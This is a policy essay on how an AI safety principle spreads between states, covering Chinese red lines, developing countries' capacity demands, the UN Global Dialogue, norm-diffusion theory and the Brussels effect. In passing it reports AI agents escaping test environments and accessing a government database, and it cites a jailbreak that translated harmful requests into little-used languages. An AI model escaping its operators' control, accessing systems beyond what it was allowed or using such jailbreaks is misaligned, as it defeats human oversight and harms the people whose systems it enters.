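Some Chinese scientists have gone well beyond the government's position. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University met Yoshua Bengio and other foreign researchers in Beijing and signed a statement of red lines. They said no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about its abilities. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, Yao and others called on developers to give governments strong evidence of safety before deploying powerful models, which is close to the strictest reading of "safety first". The same month the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a research group with offices in Beijing and Singapore, published a framework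 under which developers would set thresholds for dangerous abilities in advance and halt work that crossed them.

Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, says in Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ over how to frame and rank them. Some of the experts Tanner and colleagues brought together thought that Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously only once they saw evidence of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks. Others thought that recent American models had already begun to change policymakers' minds.

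There are signs of that change. In Framework 3.0, TC260 promises to study common guidelines for catastrophic risks. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. According to Tse, the mandatory standard for agents would be the first of its kind in the world. If its drafters apply it to models still in testing, it will cover the accidents that the Interim Measures leave out.

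## The case for building capacity first

Most of the governments that joined WAICO, China's new organisation, have no frontier developer and no public body able to test a frontier model. They have asked for years for the kind of help it promises. Many developing countries want capacity-building before they take on new safety rules. Capacity-building means help gaining the computing power, skills and institutions to use and oversee AI. The South Centre, a Geneva-based research organisation run by developing countries, calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for them in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

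The South Centre's main fear is dependence. Suppose a health ministry lets a foreign company train a model on its patients' scans and then pays to use the result. The ministry cannot repair the model or check it properly, and if the company raises its price or withdraws, the doctors who rely on it are stuck. A country with few suppliers to choose from is more exposed. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* reports that in July two coalitions of campaign groups from the Global South said a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity.

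Many of these countries also could not carry out the rules that safety advocates propose. According to the transcript in the UN's *Setting the Scene*, Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, told ministers in Geneva that most of their countries "cannot yet test these systems". If an agreement made testing compulsory, officials in London and Tokyo could run the tests, but those in Lusaka would have to trust the results. The Zambian officials might also have had little say in choosing the tests. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, from the American think tank AEI, quotes a finding that only seven countries, all developed, belonged to every significant international AI initiative before the UN set up its own.

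Some governments suspect that safety rules would also stop other countries from catching up, which extends Vance's complaint about incumbents from companies to countries. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Albanese wants the United States and China to imitate, is a precedent. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states and requires all other members to forgo nuclear weapons. India has never signed it because it considers the treaty discriminatory.

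Going without AI is harmful too. Ressa's panel told the Geneva meeting that AI had helped screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and saved thousands of patients from preventable blindness. Where there is no specialist nearby, the alternative to an imperfect model is often no diagnosis. But Joëlle Barral, another panel member, said the screening worked only because a care network already existed to treat the patients it found. A country that received cheap models but had no clinics would gain much less, so the case for building capacity is stronger when it includes skills and institutions as well as access.

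### What governments told the UN

The best evidence of how many governments think this way comes from preparations for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum that the General Assembly created in August 2025 for all its members. Many of the countries behind it prefer the UN because it is the only platform where every state can take part, according to CFR's *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Beforehand, the organisers invited anyone to submit written views. Governments were the only group that put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

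That contrast is less sharp than it sounds. The organisers' form let each respondent tick up to four of seven themes, as the copy that the OECD (2026) filled in shows, but did not ask anyone to rank them. "First" therefore probably means that more governments ticked capacity-building than any other theme, and many of them may have ticked safety as well. If 40 governments had replied, with 32 ticking capacity-building and 30 ticking safety, capacity-building would have come first even though three-quarters of them had chosen safety. The organisers received 1,532 submissions in total, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, but ITU did not say how many governments replied or how large the gap was.

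The themes also overlapped. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, ticked both safety and capacity-building, and suggested grouping safety, human rights and transparency together. A ministry worried about losing control of AI could have ticked "transparency, accountability, and human oversight" but not safety.

The result does not show a split between rich and poor countries. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, note that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent the largest share. Many of the respondents who chose safety were therefore probably from the same regions as the governments that chose capacity-building. In its written submission, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global Digital Justice Forum, one of the coalitions that complained about American and Chinese dominance,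 begins explaining its priorities with safe AI and the growing evidence of harm. Governments may have answered differently from their own campaigners because they have to provide the clinics and power stations.

Submissions closed on 30 April, more than two months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so some governments might answer differently now.

Statements at the meeting are a second kind of evidence. Three international lawyers compared them in EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) and found that universal access was the only recurring theme likely to produce commitments. They found no mention of human rights in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, or in that of a group of states that promotes AI capacity-building. China and Zambia have co-hosted events for the second group, China Daily reports. But a bloc's statement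 can include only what all its members accept. Uruguay's delegation read out the Group of 77's text (2026), and Uruguay then called in its own statement for AI grounded in international human rights law.

The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary of the meeting on 8 September. They saw agreement that countries must build "capacity, not access alone", that poorer countries need sustained investment, and that governments must protect children from AI. Their four areas of agreement do not mention loss of control or frontier models. The United Nations describes the summary as the co-chairs' own observations, which no government negotiated, so it is not binding and may leave out views that some delegations held strongly. Their successors, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, will have to work towards common understandings at the next session in New York on 3–4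 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

### New Delhi and "innovation over restraint"

Five months before Geneva, India hosted the first of the AI summits held in a developing country. Britain had called the Bletchley meeting the AI Safety Summit, while France chose AI Action Summit and India chose AI Impact Summit. The New Delhi declaration, which has 88 endorsements, also reflects this shift to a broader focus than safety. Its seven themes include access to AI resources, skills, science and economic growth, as well as secure and trusted AI.

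On safety, the declaration's supporters recognise the value of voluntary, industry-led measures and back a shared collection of testing tools, benchmarks and good practice that countries may use if they wish. They do not set a threshold at which a developer must stop or require tests before a release. For a ministry with no testers, free tools may be more useful than a demand on companies in California, though the ministry would still need someone who knows how to run them.

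At the summit, António Guterres asked for a $3 billion global fund to build AI capacity in developing countries, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*. He was still pressing for it in Geneva in July. Split equally among some 130 developing countries, the fund would provide about $23 million each. By comparison, Britain's last Budget included £500 million for AI testing and defence at home.

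India's government had set out its reasoning three months before the summit, in the India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025. One of the seven principles, "Innovation over Restraint", holds that responsible innovation should take priority over caution, all other things being equal. Because the principle only breaks ties, an Indian official considering the imagined company with two unexplained escapes could still decide that other things were not equal and hold the model back. The guidelines also include safety among their principles, and recommend a database of AI incidents and a role for India's AI safety institute. They conclude that existing laws are enough for now, which is close to the American position on regulators.

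India differs from Washington on what the state should provide. The government has arranged access to about 38,000 AI chips, which researchers and start-ups can rent at subsidised prices, so Indian officials can say they are not simply leaving AI to the market. This model is less useful for smaller countries such as Sierra Leone, which could not bargain for chips on that scale. India did not sign the September Call at its launch, but it signed the San Francisco Declaration on secure supply chains, which suits a country that hopes to become a large producer.

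### Governments that signed anyway

Other developing countries have accepted the safety principle without waiting for capacity. Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain signed the September Call, and Sierra Leone and Bahrain signed the Paris Declaration. All of these countries except Kazakhstan belong to the Group of 77, as does Singapore.

The two Gulf states are weak evidence about poor countries, because the Emirates builds its own models and very large data centres, and both governments can pay for expertise. The African signatures are better evidence. Kenya helped found the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024 as its only African member, so its interest in testing predates the summer's break-ins. South Africa used its 2025 G20 presidency to promote an AI for Africa initiative, and signed the September Call ten months after the leaders' summit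 in Johannesburg. Kenya and South Africa have also joined WAICO.

Only three of Africa's 54 states have signed either of the autumn safety texts, while 13 signed up to WAICO in July. The African Union's continental AI strategy, which governments adopted in 2024, lists reducing risks as one of five areas of work, alongside building capabilities and attracting investment. Most African governments could probably sign a text that kept this balance, but it is much less certain that they would sign one that put safety above the other areas.

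Southeast Asia has leaned further towards WAICO, China's organisation. Seven of the eleven members of ASEAN, the regional association, joined it in July, and only Singapore has signed the September Call. But countries can join WAICO and still support rules. Vietnam, which joined, passed a law in December 2025 that sorts AI systems by risk, which puts it higher on the ladder of acceptance than several signatories of the Call.

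Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, offered a different set of principles at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. He wanted AI governance to provide protection, help people fulfil their potential and share prosperity (The Nation, 2026). He rejected the choice between innovation and regulation and called for "trusted progress". The dangers he listed were biased algorithms, hate speech, fake news and misuse by people who want to evade accountability. The reported speech did not mention models escaping human control. A government with these worries could support a statement that AI must be safe but mean something quite different by it than Støre or Burnham would. Anutin also said that developing nations should help to shape AI, not just use it, which is a milder form of the South Centre's complaint.

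### Where safety and capacity compete

In Geneva, Guterres asked for any future agreement to prioritise safety, especially for children, and for wider access for the billions of people whom AI has not reached, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Some kinds of spending serve both aims.

Language is the clearest case. Ressa told the ministers that machine translation into Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, had turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. A developer in San Francisco is unlikely to catch such an error without Tigrinya speakers to look for it. If a fund trained a team of testers in Ethiopia, patients there would get a safer tool and the country would gain skilled staff. People elsewhere would benefit too,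 because criminals anywhere could exploit a model's weaknesses in a particular language. In 2023 researchers at Brown University got GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to comply with harmful requests 79% of the time by translating them into little-used languages such as Zulu.

Incident response also serves both. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). A poorer country might never have noticed. A team that can trace a runaway agent can also deal with the ransomware gangs that attack hospitals now, so the money is well spent even if the country never faces a runaway agent. Thailand and the UN's drugs and crime office have developed SHIELD, a platform for sharing information across borders about online crime and trafficking.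 Governments could set up a similar channel for AI incidents, or perhaps extend SHIELD.

Aneja and Gupta propose a cheaper approach, in which the Dialogue would equip governments with disclosure rules, procurement standards and ways to report incidents. A ministry that refuses to buy a model until it has seen the test results learns about the risks and is better placed to negotiate the price. They also challenge an assumption behind much of the case for building capacity, that more access to AI is good in itself. More access may only bring a country more of a brittle technology, while foreign companies profit.

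In other cases governments do have to choose. Suppose a ministry in Sierra Leone can afford ten AI engineers. Checking whether frontier models could help someone make a biological weapon takes rare specialists and must be repeated with every release, and the British institute already does such work. The ten engineers would add little to it, and would have no time left to find out whether a maternity clinic's chatbot gives dangerous advice. The capacity argument is persuasive here, because Sierra Leone would do better to use Britain's results, if Britain will share them, and have its own engineers test systems that nobody else will.

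Small delegations have the same problem with their time. The Geneva organisers ran up to two thematic discussions at once, so a country with a single AI expert had to miss some of them. Every new summit, network and working group on frontier safety takes up more of that person's time.

The hardest conflict is over open-weight models, and it would remain even if money were plentiful. A government that has downloaded a model can adapt it to local languages and keep it whatever Washington or Beijing decides. People who interpret the safety principle as requiring human control would forbid publishing a dangerous model's weights because nobody can take the copies back. The ban would affect poorer countries most, since they are the least able to train a replacement. Negotiators could narrow the dispute by banning only models above an agreed level of hacking or weapons ability, because translating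 leaflets and reading scans do not require the strongest models. Poor countries would still want a say in setting that level.

Governments cannot put off either aim until they have achieved the other. Barral told the Geneva meeting that AI had cut the time a new technology takes to spread from decades to months, so foreign models will reach most countries long before those countries have trained enough inspectors. A government without a frontier developer cannot make frontier research safer by regulating its own companies. It can offer its signature, access to its market and its local knowledge, and ask for money and training in return, much as poorer countries did when they agreed to give up chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The leaders behind the September Call have not yet offered any money.

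## How norms spread between states with different regulatory traditions

A government that accepts the safety principle has to fit it into its own laws and administrative habits, which differ greatly between countries. Political scientists have long studied how norms, the standards of conduct that states expect of one another, spread between countries. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the life of a norm into the stages of emergence, cascade and internalisation.

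A norm emerges when people known as norm entrepreneurs persuade a few governments that an accepted practice is wrong. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859, had to persuade commanders not to treat captured doctors as spoils of war. The first Geneva Convention grew out of his campaign. The norm may then cascade, with more governments adopting it largely because others have. Their leaders want to look legitimate, to belong, and to have other leaders think well of them. Once states have internalised a norm, hardly anybody argues about it. Few people now debate whether women should vote, for example.

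The safety principle is still emerging. Støre, Stubb and Guterres are promoting it, and most of its supporters cite particular alarming incidents, such as the summer's break-ins. If support began to cascade, a government with no frontier developer and no worried voters would sign because its neighbours had. Finnemore and Sikkink also expect states that are unsure of their international standing to be the most eager to adopt new norms. This fits Australia, which was campaigning for a Security Council seat at the time.

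### The one-third threshold

Finnemore and Sikkink conclude that a norm rarely tips into a cascade of rapid adoption before a third of states have adopted it. Campaigners for women's suffrage needed more than 80 years, from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 until 1930, to win over 20 states, about a third of those that existed at the time. About 48 more followed in the next 20 years, many without pressure at home. The ban on land mines spread much faster. About 60 states, again roughly a third, supported it by May 1997, and by Finnemore and Sikkink's count 124 had joined the treaty that December.

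The safety principle would need the support of 65 states to reach a third of the UN's 193 members. How close it is depends on which states count as supporters and which text is used to measure support.

| Way of counting | States | Share of 193 | Still needed for 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch signatories of the September Call | 20 | 10% | 45 |
| Signatories of the Call or the Paris Declaration | 24 | 12% | 41 |
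| The Call, with the EU's signature counted for all 27 members | 39 | 20% | 26 |
| Either text, with the EU counted the same way | 42 | 22% | 23 |
| New Delhi declaration (88 endorsements, including some organisations) | Up to 88 | Up to 46% | Probably none |

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries and the European Commission as signatories a day after the launch, which would change the first and third totals to 21 and 40. Counting the EU's signature as support from all its members is generous either way, since 19 of the 27 national governments did not sign at launch.

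Counting states cannot settle the matter, as the New Delhi figure shows. By that measure the world passed the threshold in February 2026, but only for a voluntary text in which safety is one theme among several. The suffrage count is also stricter than any count of signatures, because a state had to change its law to be included, while the AI count requires only that its leader sign a statement.

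The finding that cascades rarely start before a third of states adopt a norm does not imply that they start once a third have. Many of the women who campaigned for the vote also campaigned against alcohol, but temperance never reached a critical mass. Finnemore and Sikkink say that nobody has a theory of why norms tip, and that some states matter more than others. A country that neither makes nor uses land mines adds little to a ban on them, and most signatories of the Call are in a similar position because they have no frontier AI developer.

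A norm's content may matter as much as its number of supporters. Researchers whom Finnemore and Sikkink cite think that norms spread best when they are clear and specific, build on norms that states already accept, and protect vulnerable people from bodily harm with an obvious cause. Protecting children from AI meets these conditions better than preventing loss of control does. At their June summit, G7 leaders agreed on commitments about AI and children, but Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts did not mention the group's own reporting scheme for advanced AI. Supporters of the Call could improve their chances by describing an escaped model as a burglar, because a break-in has an identifiable victim and nearly every state already punishes hacking.

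### How a rule crosses a border

Researchers who study policy diffusion, the spread of policies between governments, usually name four routes. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) lists them as learning, competition, coercion and the building of shared norms, which many scholars call emulation.

A stronger state can coerce a weaker one by making the rule a condition of something the weaker state needs. Macron's proposal to admit only companies that accept the Paris principles would apply the same pressure to firms. Coercion works poorly against the powerful, whom campaigners can only persuade. A government that gives in may also pass the law and never enforce it.

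When governments compete, they adjust their rules to keep investment or match a rival, which can loosen the rules as easily as tighten them. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* compares the American and Chinese plans of July 2025. Washington had downgraded safety and Beijing had slowly begun to discuss it more, so the two had ended up in roughly the same place, treating safety as a legitimate concern that came second to growth. It is hard to prove that competition caused this, because two governments that never looked at each other could also have decided that growth came first.

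Learning happens when officials study what worked abroad. Most people would like governments to take this route, but there is not much to study yet. South Korea's AI law is less than a year old and the EU has not begun to apply many of its own duties, so a ministry that copies either one has little evidence of how those rules work in practice.

Emulation is adopting a norm in order to look like a respected state. International organisations, consultants and professional networks spread model policies between governments. A government can adopt the wording of these policies without the staff or legal powers needed to carry them out. Similar wording does not prove that a norm spread. Two ministries facing the same problem may choose similar words independently, because there are few terms for describing AI.

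Amitav Acharya, a political scientist, objected in 2004 that such accounts treat the receiving states as pupils. In Acharya's theory of localisation, local officials and thinkers combine the parts of a foreign idea that suit them with existing beliefs and discard the rest. The main cases came from Southeast Asia, where governments in the 1990s accepted regular security talks with outside powers but resisted proposals that would have let neighbours interfere in one another's affairs. The theory describes a country like Singapore well. But almost anything short of outright refusal counts as localisation, so the theory does not show how much of an idea a government can discard before it has rejected the idea.

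### The Brussels effect

The best-known theory of how European rules spread is the "Brussels effect", in which the EU shapes rules worldwide through the size of its market, without having to persuade other governments. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named it in 2012, as *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) describes two steps. First, Guatemalan firms that want European customers will follow the EU's AI rules, even though no Guatemalan law requires it. Then they will probably lobby their own government to impose the same rules on competitors that sell only at home.

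The main criticism is that companies can vary their compliance with AI law by country. When the EU tightened data protection, firms rebuilt their databases and had no reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. But an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, giving full documentation to a customer in Munich and very little to one in Lima. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports this argument and a reply to it, which is that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for safety measures in the model itself, and developers are unlikely to build a separate, less safe model for each market.

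EU testing requirements carry over only partly to other countries. When a company tests a model to meet EU rules, it is testing the same model that people elsewhere use, and it can fix the problems it finds for all of them. But it can still withhold the results from a Kenyan regulator who has no right to see them. The Brussels effect could therefore make models safer in Kenya without giving Kenya any control over them.

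Other critics accept that the effect exists but dislike it. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) collects warnings that European rules suit neither the economies nor the enforcement capacity of many developing countries. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) objects to treating a company's compliance as approval of European values, since the company may be complying only to manage risk. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, describes an alternative in which the EU's AI Act is one approach among several and regulators learn from each other's attempts. This alternative is closer to what Singapore and Japan want.

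### One clause in six systems

If six governments all accepted the sentence "developers must test a frontier model before release", the officials applying it would differ from country to country in their powers and in their ideas about what a rule is for.

European officials would treat an AI model much as they treat a lift or a toy, whose maker has to show that it meets safety requirements before selling it. This precautionary tradition lets regulators act before anyone is hurt. American federal officials would more likely publish a voluntary standard and leave the rest to the courts, where a company that ignored its own alarming test results would have trouble defending itself. Chinese officials would ask whether the state had approved the service. In Japan and Singapore, a ministry would publish guidance and expect companies to follow it.

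The table shows how the clause would apply to the imagined company with the two unexplained escapes, assuming the model is powerful enough to fall under the strictest rules in each place.

| Place | What "test before release" becomes | Who judges the result | What happens to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | A legal duty to run adversarial tests and reduce serious risks | The developer, though the EU's AI Office can run its own tests | It must deal with the escapes, or risk a fine or an order to withdraw the model |
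| United States (federal) | Voluntary early access for officials under Executive Order 14409 | The developer, and a court if somebody sues | It may release, but its test records could be used against it later |
| China | A security assessment before a public service opens | The internet regulator | It could pass, because the assessment concentrates on the model's answers |
| South Korea | Risk management throughout the model's life, with results sent to the government | The developer, under a ministry that can order corrections | It may have to fix the fault, and faces a small fine if it ignores an order |
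| Japan | Guidance for all, and a verification step for suppliers to the government | The developer, and the public body that is buying | It may sell to the public but could lose government customers |
| Singapore | Published methods that companies may choose to use | The developer and its customers | It may release with or without running the tests |

A diplomat from any of the six could truthfully tell a summit that their country supports testing before release.

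Whether a rule is legally binding is a poor guide to whether companies follow it, however. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but *Audit Cards* (2025) judges it close to binding in effect, because a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the AI Act and nobody knows what else would satisfy the Act. In Japan, a 2026 guideline on buying generative AI uses check sheets to require tests before release and after any major update. The guideline creates no enforceable duty, but a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", citing telecommunications guidance that kept out a supplier it never named. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no fines and depends on the same habit of cooperation.

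Singapore relies more on tools. It publishes AI Verify, a testing framework that names specific attacks a tester should try, and a starter kit for testing applications built on language models. Its 2024 framework for generative AI proposes a baseline set of safety tests and, eventually, official accreditation for testers. In its 2023 national strategy, the government promised to test frontier models itself, but this is the only firm commitment, and it does not bind companies.

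### What has spread so far

South Korea has borrowed most visibly from other jurisdictions. *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Eichen) reports that the Act, in force since 22 January 2026, follows the EU's AI Act and a Colorado law in sorting AI by risk. The government also hoped to influence other countries by moving early, according to *Why South Korea is vying to be first to regulate AI* (Jie, 2026). Operators of "high-impact" AI, which includes AI used for student assessment, must provide for human oversight and make efforts to assess the effects on fundamental rights. Developers of the most powerful models have separate safety duties.

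South Korea changed the European design to cover fewer models. EU law presumes that a model carries systemic risk, meaning society-wide risk, if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. South Korea sets the threshold at 10^26, and a model must also be state of the art and pose a severe risk. Penalties are also light. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* gives a maximum fine of 30 million won, roughly $20,000, for breaches such as ignoring a correction order, and the government promised companies a one-year grace period. Schwab and colleagues list a binding Korean duty to evaluate models in their analysis of testing rules, but state in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU has one.

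The law has nevertheless changed what foreign companies have to consider. The U.S. International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises exporters to check their compliance before they launch in Korea.

Elsewhere the AI Act has led to more draft bills than laws. Norway is incorporating it into domestic legislation, but Switzerland has preferred small changes to existing laws, according to Bologa's *Burying the Brussels Effect*. Vietnam has a risk-based law, but Chile, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria have only drafted bills, which would place binding testing duties on developers. None had passed by the end of July 2026. Chile's bill, which follows the European text closely, has been before the legislature since 2024. Universities, companies and campaigners opposed it at public hearings, and the administration that took office in March has not backed it.

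Other countries have also mostly borrowed the half of the Act that is less useful for frontier safety. The EU regulates AI both by use, such as in hiring or medicine, and by how powerful the underlying model is. Schwab and colleagues found that the rules on high-risk uses had spread to other countries, but that South Korea was the only country outside the EU to attach duties to a property of the model itself. This makes sense for a country with no frontier developer, because its officials can inspect a bank that uses a model far more easily than the laboratory that trained it.

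### The EU's own delay

The EU then postponed its rules for high-risk systems, the half of the AI Act that others were copying. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 29 June the member states approved a law that moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The technical standards, national bodies and assessment procedures that companies would need were all late, as Digital Watch Observatory's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* explains.

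A government in Santiago or Abuja could take the EU's delay as a reason not to copy the Act, because even 27 fairly rich states could not build the machinery for it in time. Or it could copy the Act and allow longer for the standards. The delay does not weaken the EU's case on frontier models, because it left the rules for general-purpose models in place (DLA Piper, 2026).

In the same law, the EU banned AI systems that make nude images of real people without their consent, or sexual images of children, starting in December 2026. Legislators agreed much more easily on a harm with an obvious victim than on how to certify a hiring tool, as Finnemore and Sikkink's account of successful norms would predict.

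### What the counts of policies show

Two studies published in August 2026 measure how similar national AI policies have become. In one of them, *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched 205 countries and territories, found 95 with a national AI strategy, and coded 74 strategies that were public and in English. Sixty-eight (92%) endorse the ethical use of AI, but only 23 (31%) include human rights among their goals, and fewer than 30 concentrate on legislation or regulation. African national strategies are the closest to their regional strategy. Leaving out strategies in other languages could bias the sample, and the coding records whether a strategy mentions something, not whether the government has spent money on it.

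Schwab and colleagues examined legal force more closely in 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and Britain. They found 136 provisions on testing or verifying general-purpose AI in 16 of the 20. Only six are in binding law. Ninety rely on self-assessment, while 30 allow for an independent third party. They write that the jurisdictions "converge on form, but diverge on force". They used AI to help extract much of the data and had outside experts check the findings for each jurisdiction.

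Neither study can show that one government influenced another, because both compare texts. But they suggest that governments agree on broad wording quickly and adopt binding duties much more slowly, which is what emulation would produce.

Voters seem to want more than this. KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, and around 70% thought that AI needed regulation. When the Pew Research Center polled 25 countries in early 2025, a median of 53% of adults trusted the EU to regulate AI well, against 37% for the United States and 27% for China. If norms spread faster from states that others admire, European rules have an advantage despite their slow progress in legislatures. But both surveys came before the summer's break-ins, and they asked about regulation in general, so they don't distinguish people who fear fake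 videos from people who fear an escaped model.

### Shared outcomes, separate rules

Singapore's government thinks that countries should stop trying to make their laws alike. In his 24 September speech listing the safeguards he wanted, Tan Kiat How said that countries need enough common ground "so that competition does not become recklessness". He also asked for consistency in what evaluators measure and for communication channels that stay open even when rivalry is intense. Each country would then decide whether a statute, a contract or a ministry's advice was the best way to achieve this.

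Lee describes Tan's working example. The payment companies Ant International, Mastercard and Visa run separate networks with their own rules. They are working with Singapore's central bank on common ways to identify an AI agent that makes a purchase, so that a shop on any network can tell whom the agent is acting for without the networks having to merge.

Japan has pursued the same idea since 2023, when it led the G7's Hiroshima Process, a set of guidelines for developers of the most advanced AI. Participating companies report on their safety practices in a common format, whatever the law in their home country requires. Sixteen of Schwab and colleagues' 20 jurisdictions belong to the process's wider Friends Group. Takaichi expressed the same idea in her Paris remarks.

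The approach suits the safety principle because it requires less of each legislature. A European law and a Japanese procurement rule could both lead a company to run the same test of a model's hacking ability and report the result on the same scale. The approach would also survive changes of government better than a single treaty text, since a country could replace its statute without leaving the agreement.

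Sharing outcomes while keeping different rules, however, depends on people being able to compare the outcomes, and at present they often can't. Developers who sell in both Brussels and Seoul already face two definitions of a powerful model. Schwab and colleagues found that most testing provisions name a kind of test but leave out the benchmark, the threshold and what counts as failure. Two governments with such provisions can each announce that a model passed, and a third can't tell whether they mean the same thing. Tan's request for consistent measurement is therefore the most important part of the Singaporean position, because without it countries would have different rules and no way to check whether they share outcomes.

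### A principle that keeps its name

This flexibility is risky because a government can adapt the principle until only the phrase remains. The instruments that Schwab and colleagues collected already address loss of control in four different ways. Ethics guidelines in the United Arab Emirates say that AI must not autonomously hurt or deceive people. An assessment framework in the Australian state of New South Wales calls for limits on self-copying and a switch that stops the system in real time. India's guidelines call for a person to approve critical actions. Under the EU's code of practice, developers commit not to proceed in certain circumstances. All four are reasonable local versions of one idea, but they share no threshold, so a model could breach one and satisfy the other three.

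Some adaptations remove the part of a norm that makes it effective. A developer can carry out a risk assessment of its own model without sending the report to anyone, and fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions in the sample require anyone to share the result with a named authority. Most countries with a public testing institute have given it no power to act on its findings. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", in which governments use ethical language without acting on it and so lose the public's trust.

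A country's version of the safety principle has substance only if officials can name a test result that would delay a release, someone outside the company would see that result, and that person could act on it. Singapore's voluntary toolkit meets neither the first condition nor the third, although a large customer could supply the missing pressure by refusing to buy. A binding law can also fall short. For example, other governments would learn little from China's approval of a chatbot about whether the model could escape its operators' control.

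An outsider who answers these questions from documents alone can also be misled. The central bank of the Emirates issues its AI guidance as soft law, but a bank that ignored it would risk its licence. A Japanese ministry that quietly stopped buying from the imagined company would have done more to follow the principle than a legislature whose strict bill never left committee, but no list of signatories or statutes would record the ministry's decision.

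Even an empty commitment can cause a government trouble later. Finnemore and Sikkink noticed that the United States, which refused to join the land-mine ban, kept explaining why it needed mines in South Korea. It would not have needed to explain itself unless it recognised that a norm was forming. A government that has accepted "test before release" and then lets an untested model go on sale will have to give a reason, and journalists and opposition parties can point to its signature when they ask for one.

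## Whether the principle can spread without the United States and China

A government can apply the safety principle to every company it regulates and still leave its citizens exposed to unsafe AI, because nearly all frontier models come from the United States and China. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical when a norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state's support. The United States and China are the two obvious critical states for AI, and neither has signed the September Call or the Paris Declaration.

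### Why the two countries count for so much

The UN scientific panel estimates that the United States and China together have about nine-tenths of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers. American companies make the strongest models, and Chinese companies make many of the strongest models that anyone can download.

Washington also decides who may buy the best chips. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that the most advanced chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product. On 16 November the Commerce Department acted against Chinese companies that rent better chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia,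 Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless they are headquartered in the United States. Singapore signed the September Call, but the computing power it can host now depends partly on officials in Washington.

Suppose ten companies train frontier models, nine of them American or Chinese and one French, and each has an independent 2% chance of a serious accident in any year. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If only the French company became perfectly safe, the chance would fall to 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. If only the other nine did, it would fall to 2%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why French rules for French companies would be worth having but would leave most of the danger in place.

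### What the middle powers control

France can regulate French companies and also decide which models its hospitals may buy. Leaders such as Albanese think middle powers can use this kind of influence to shape AI without waiting for Washington and Beijing. Canadian prime minister Mark Carney told an Asia-Pacific meeting on 18 November that it was "past time" for international frameworks, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Canada has signed both autumn safety texts.

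The middle powers' strongest tool is access to their markets, because a developer that makes a model safer to keep its European customers usually makes it safer for everyone else too.

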